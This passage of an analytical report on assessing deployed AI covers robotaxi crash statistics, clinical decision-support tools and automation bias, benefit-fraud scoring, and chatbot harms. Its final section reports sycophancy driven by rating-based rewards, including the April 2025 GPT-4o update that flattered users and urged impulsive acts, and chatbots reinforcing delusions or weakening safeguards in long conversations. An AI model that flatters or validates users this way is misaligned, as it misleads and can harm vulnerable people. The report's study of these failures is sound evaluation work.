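The count may also be slightly too low. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, or 35 fewer, which again implies about three crashes. The fleet then drove another 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20 more, but Waymo's total did not change. This could be chance, since Waymo's earlier rate would have produced only about two more. But Waymo counts a serious crash only once a police report confirms the injury, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. In June 2026 an SUV ran into a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The one Phoenix-area crash in the count is probably a death in Tempe in 2025, so the Scottsdale crash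 seems to be missing. If seven crashes were missing, Waymo would still be 83% below the benchmark.

The benchmark combines police crash records with estimates of how far people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi's record is that of a single driver, so comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

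Waymo leaves freeways out of its figures for human drivers because its own cars have driven few miles on them. This keeps the comparison fair but limits the results to surface streets. In the cities Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of the crashes that human drivers reported to police happened on interstates and freeways.

People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without that correction, the human rate for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because no estimate exists for airbag crashes. If police miss some of these crashes too, the table understates the human rates for them.

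### Objections and outside checks

Critics think automated vehicles should have to beat a higher standard than the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog USA made this point in the headline *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Waymo replies that comparing with the average shows what happens when robotaxis replace the driving people actually do, and that nobody can work out a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a comparison with people in the newest cars, from an insurance study Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people in the newest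 cars. This answers only part of the objection, because people in new cars can still be drunk.

Another complaint, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing them with human drivers on the same kinds of streets is fair, but the results still cover only those streets. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, for example.

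Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, with no occupants to injure. Waymo responds that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that injured someone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes and 28% of driverless cars' crashes. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44%. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

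The main independent study is by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute. They started with 1,692 federal crash records for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, trivial contacts and incidents on private property, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of these to the police, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

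The researchers call their judgements subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a yes, so any bias seems to have been against Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and adds that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

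The results for San Francisco are harder to interpret. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there, which Streetsblog USA suggests may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable to police. The two human benchmarks for injury crashes are also far apart, at 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's figures. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense districts its cars serve. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly after the correction. Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on its weighting method. Against the corrected IIHS benchmark, Waymo's current rate there would still be about 64% lower.

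Jang's study compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it didn't need mileage and could include every operator. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, while for human drivers the two are equal by definition.

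These studies all rely on crash reports written by the companies, which is a weakness. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts and compared its answers with the contact points recorded in separate fields of the form. Those fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the separate fields for the rear-end result, but anyone who relies on the written accounts should expect them to favour the operator.

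### The arithmetic of rare deaths

People care most about deaths, but they are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving provides little evidence about their rate. If fatal crashes occur independently and a fleet should expect μ of them over the distance it has driven, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ). This chance falls to 5% when μ is 3.0, so 3.0 is the highest μ compatible with no deaths at 95% confidence. Dividing 3.0 by the miles driven gives an upper bound on the death rate.

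Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars in 2016. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This was a strong argument against expecting test drives to show before launch that the cars were safe enough.

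With one fatal crash, the condition becomes e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05, which gives μ = 4.74. With two, it becomes e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) = 0.05, which gives μ = 6.30.

| Fatal collisions | Upper bound on μ | Upper bound per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.9 |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it thinks it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At least two fatal collisions had involved its driverless cars by the end of June 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another car hit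 him and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph.

Both deaths belong in the comparison, even though neither looks like the Waymo's fault. The human figures also include blameless drivers, such as those hit while stopped at a red light, so removing such cases from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

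Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles off the freeway, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. They were in two, or 0.7 per 100 million miles. That is a third of the human rate, but the upper bound of the estimate is 2.3, just above the human rate. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 6% chance of having so few fatal crashes. It is reasonable to think that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, though the evidence falls just short of the usual standard of proof.

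With no further deaths, the fleet would have met that standard at about 286 million miles. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). If that counts as a third death, the distance needed rises to about 352 million miles.

The human rate of 2.2 is also uncertain. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives much lower national figures, about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. But those figures include freeways and count deaths, whereas the 2.2 counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. The 2.2 is the better benchmark for Waymo, but it may be too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% for human drivers. If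 Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill, the right benchmark would be lower and the case for Waymo weaker.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but a 95% drop in serious crashes need not mean a 95% drop in deaths. For human drivers, the two benchmarks suggest that roughly one serious crash in ten is fatal. For Waymo the figure would be two in three, because by its own definition both deaths should be among its three serious crashes, though three crashes are too few to establish a ratio. Many versions of the software drove those 271 million miles, so by the time the statistics on deaths are conclusive, they will mostly describe older versions.

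### What crash rates miss

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In one case, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

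Waymo's comparison excludes that crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The exclusion is defensible, since police records of human drivers' crashes don't list uninvolved vehicles either. But robotaxis may stop dead in traffic lanes more often than people do, so applying the same exclusion to both can still leave out more of the harm robotaxis cause.

Delays to emergency services also rarely appear in the data companies must report, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

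An average crash rate also hides failures that affect many vehicles at once. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go shut down across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A few crashes would hardly change the company's rate over the more than 118 million driverless miles it had reported.

The clearest example is how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. US drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing, and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. A violation without a collision doesn't count toward a crash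 rate, however close the car came to a child. The cars also shared this fault without any part being broken.

In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars to correct software that had failed to keep them stopped for school buses, and said that all of them had received the update by mid-November. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the update. In safety-case terms, Waymo's claim that its cars would stay stopped for school buses had failed, and it apparently failed again after the fix.

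Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure of this hazard than violations per mile. The rate could be compared before and after the update, and with the rate for human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. The calculation used for rare deaths applies here too, but it requires far less data. To show with 95% confidence that an updated car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet of 2,895 cars would collect nearly that many if each car encountered one stopped bus.

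## Assessing decision support: wrong advice that people act on

Decision support software harms people through the decisions its users make. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation or ignore a right one, and an assessor who tests only the software will see neither mistake.

Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90% of cases. Doctors accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 10% of its right answers in favor of a wrong diagnosis. If they otherwise get the diagnosis right, their error rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. The developer then halves the program's errors, but the new version interrupts so often that doctors reject 20% of its right answers, which raises their error rate to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 22%. Patients would be worse off even though the new version would score better on any accuracy test. These numbers are invented, but researchers have observed real doctors making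 both mistakes.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it.

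In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was therefore 33%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly gave no alert, was 83%.

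| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,950 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 843 of about 6,950 alerts (12%) were right. Alerts for the same number of patients chosen at random would have been right 7% of the time.

The share of alerts that are right depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested:

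share right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The same model would be right in about one alert in three on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, but in only about one in 52 where 1% do. A vendor can therefore quote an accurate sensitivity and specificity without telling a hospital how many false alarms to expect.

Epic's own results had looked better, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that defining sepsis by billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, some of the model's correct warnings may have given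 doctors little new information.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version on the same patients. The new model is clearly better, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

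The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning in only about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably obviously ill on arrival, so the difference may matter less than it seems.

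Vendors can also count false alarms in different ways. The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes. If an alert counts as correct whenever the patient develops sepsis later in the same stay, staff must handle four to eight alerts for each correct one. If sepsis has to follow within 12 hours, they must handle 21 to 35.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

A false alert does little damage if the doctor recognises it as false. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes doctors less likely to recognise it.

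In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
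|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it doesn't show how much harm such a system would do in a clinic. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so the drop is measured against readings made with good advice rather than unaided readings. Sánchez also points out that the system's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is better evidence that bad advice can mislead experienced specialists than of how often it would.

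Sánchez describes a smaller British study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. If that is common, a hospital can't assume the software's misses are harmless, since doctors may overlook cancers they would have found unaided.

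Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for weak spots in brain arteries. When the software flagged something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, but it stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

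Language models add a further difficulty because their fluent explanations can sound convincing even when they are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

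The effect of each wrong answer was probably larger than that. If the score covers all six cases and the three without planted errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The result doesn't show that training is useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done worse.

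Doctors also make mistakes that happen to match the software's, and an assessor shouldn't blame the software for those. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to separate them from mistakes the software causes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the unaided consultations, the assistant still ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. The 17-point difference is a fairer estimate of automation bias than the 55.8%, though the trial was too small to rule out chance.

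The assistant still helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of aided consultations and 62.3% of unaided ones. The cases were deliberately hard, and the unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher. This is promising, but the traffic light also relies on language models. If all the models share a mistake, the light will show green beside a wrong answer,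 and the doctor may then be more confident than with no light.

Some evidence from practice also points against automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) examined whether doctors in a clinical trial were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. That suggests the doctors weren't copying, although the notes would also look alike if they had mostly ignored the chatbot.

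### Where support has helped

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

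Even with the extra detections, the radiologists might have come to rely on the software and overlooked other cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final paper, therefore reports cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so there was no sign that radiologists using the software missed more cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

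The base-rate calculation also gives a much better result here, even though cancer was roughly eight times rarer than sepsis was at Michigan, affecting about 8 women in 1,000. Specificity was 98.5%, so screening wrongly recalled only about 15 women in 1,000, and about three in ten of all the women recalled had cancer. These results are for radiologists and software working together, which is what an assessor needs to know.

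Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked area quickly, but that checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits an earlier trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 apparently made little use of its better answers.

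The results from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, are harder to interpret. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark means advice is available, and a red alert means the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who referred a child to a specialist because of the tool and said she would otherwise have sent the child home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

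Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

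Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial in the same network (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

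One reason may be that clinicians didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. The main hazard here was that people ignored good advice, the opposite of what the mammogram experiment tested.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found signs of this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers there wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians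 who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

The Nigerian health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. A vendor that promises a person will review every recommendation should have to show that the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

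### Losing the skill to catch errors

A tool that improves decisions today may also make its users worse at spotting its errors later. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths, compared with 40.4% without the software.

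In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. Across 1,443 such procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so different patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may have become less attentive when no software was helping them. The reason makes little difference to a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma, but it matters to the hospital because attention might recover quickly when the software fails, while a lost skill would not.

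Loss of skill can also distort later trials. If doctors get worse at working unaided, comparing aided and unaided doctors will make the software look more useful each year, even if it hasn't improved. An assessor should ask for data on how well doctors performed before they started using the software.

### Decisions about rights and money

Wrong scores can stay hidden longer in a benefits office than in a hospital. A patient with untreated sepsis gets visibly worse, but a family wrongly accused of fraud looks much the same in the records as a guilty one unless somebody reopens the case.

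In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority's software wrongly marked thousands of families as likely fraudsters. The authority had used a risk score since 2013, and the government did not resign over the affair until January 2021. The software treated applicants without Dutch nationality as riskier, so its errors repeatedly affected immigrant families. A random error might cost a family one payment before someone corrects it, but a family whose nationality raises its score is likely to be flagged again at the next check.

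If 1% of claims were fraudulent and the software were as accurate as Epic's first sepsis model, 51 of every 52 families it flagged would be innocent. An official could in principle clear them all, but one who sees only a high score has little to check it against and may take an ordinary mistake on a form as confirmation of fraud.

Records of past investigations can then seem to confirm the error. Suppose 2% of families make fraudulent claims in each of two groups of 10,000. Officials investigate 1,000 families in the first group and 4,000 in the second, and find 20 and 80 frauds. Software trained on the list of proven frauds will rate the second group as four times as risky and send officials back to it. The officials will also have investigated 3,920 innocent families in the second group, compared with 980 in the first.

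Leaving nationality or race out of the data doesn't solve the problem. Sánchez describes US software that chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as less in need. Researchers who examined the records of 49,618 patients estimated that using a direct measure of illness would raise the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem, and a doctor or official handling one case at a time could hardly have noticed it.

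### Testing in the right order

An assessor should start by validating the tool locally, then try it with the people who will use it, and keep monitoring it after launch. Each step catches problems the previous one can't, but each can give false reassurance.

Local validation means running the software on the organisation's own cases and comparing its output with what happened. It is cheap, and nobody has to act on the output. Epic's second model shows why it is useful. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected.

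This step fails if the record of what happened is wrong. Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a culture taken, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would not appear as a missed case. The problem is worse in a benefits office, because nobody investigates most low-scoring claims. The office should check a random sample of all claims, even though this will bother some innocent families.

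Small samples also make a tool's accuracy hard to measure. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases on record can estimate a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 14 percentage points either way. If a minority group accounts for five of those cases, the hospital can't usefully estimate the tool's sensitivity for that group.

The next step is to test the person and the tool together. The trial should measure how well people do unaided, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Planting errors is acceptable with written cases or simulated patients, but not with real patients. In such a trial, doctors may be less careful than in practice because nobody can get hurt, or more careful because they know someone is watching. Reviewers should have as much time per case as they would at work.

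Trials in real clinics avoid this problem but need many participants. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. This tempts researchers to judge the notes instead, which the Nigerian study suggests is unreliable. Language models also change faster than trials finish. The Penda trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared about a year later. A hospital that replaces the model should at least repeat the simulated tests.

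The last step is monitoring, which is needed because performance can drift as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in software that the US veterans' health service uses, but warns that drift could be greater elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

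When software helps doctors prevent harm, monitoring can understate its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients are heading for a serious complication, the software flags 60 of them, and doctors prevent it in 30 of those. The records show 70 complications, of which the software flagged 30. Its sensitivity seems to have fallen from 60% to 43%, and the 30 patients whose complications were prevented count as false alarms. If the hospital retrains the software on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as low risk.

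The bias can also go the other way. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis, so a false alert can end up being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates at the four health systems didn't change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

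Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose using causal inference to estimate what would have happened if doctors hadn't intervened. The estimate can only be as good as the hospital's record of why doctors treated each patient. Withholding alerts from a few randomly chosen patients would give a more reliable estimate, but few hospitals would do that with sepsis. Assessment is easier for a benefits office, which can keep paying every flagged family until an investigation is complete, so that the score alone doesn't put anyone into debt, and then compare how often investigations find fraud in each group.

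## Assessing chatbots: harm through conversation

Only the user can catch a chatbot's bad reply, and the user may be too unwell to judge it. The worst known cases involve suicide or delusions (beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). Some deaths have led to lawsuits, and some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Researchers now understand fairly well how these conversations go wrong, but they know much less about how often this happens or how many of the users would have become ill anyway.

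### How harm builds up

The harm usually starts when a user tells the chatbot about a belief or some distress. He might say that his neighbours are spying on him, or that he has discovered how to travel faster than light.

The chatbot then tends to agree, partly because of how developers train it. The model writes replies, and the developers score them with reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some of these signals measure whether people like a reply, and people often like agreement. The resulting flattery and excessive agreement are called *sycophancy*.

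The exchange then repeats, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now includes both the user's claim and its own endorsement of it. The user may become more confident and make a bolder claim. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts to produce delusional thinking, but describes this mechanism as provisional.

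In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that even validation and empathy can do harm if they reinforce whatever is driving the user's illness. Praise for an ambitious plan is harmless for most people, but it can reinforce the overconfidence of someone in a manic episode who is already barely sleeping.

Safeguards also seem to weaken as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) gave language models real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts, and checked whether the models' replies discouraged self-harm. The replies failed to do so 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the input included 350 earlier messages. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of the rise may come from comparing different conversations.

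### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of excessive agreement is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

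OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but a test of whether users like a model can't detect a fault that makes them like it more. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

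First impressions can mislead developers even without such a fault. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it acted warm, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a bond with the user. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trains on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people want this behaviour in the long run.

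The update also exposed many users to the same fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the release took two days. A slower release would have reached fewer people before anyone noticed the fault.

The older GPT-4o stayed in use for much longer. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out, restored it after some paying users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the model "was causing some users harm". Removing a harmful model can distress people who have become attached to it, so an assessor should ask how the developer plans to withdraw one.

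### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
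|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it applies year-old rates to a larger and probably different group of users. The rows also can't be added, since some people show more than one sign.

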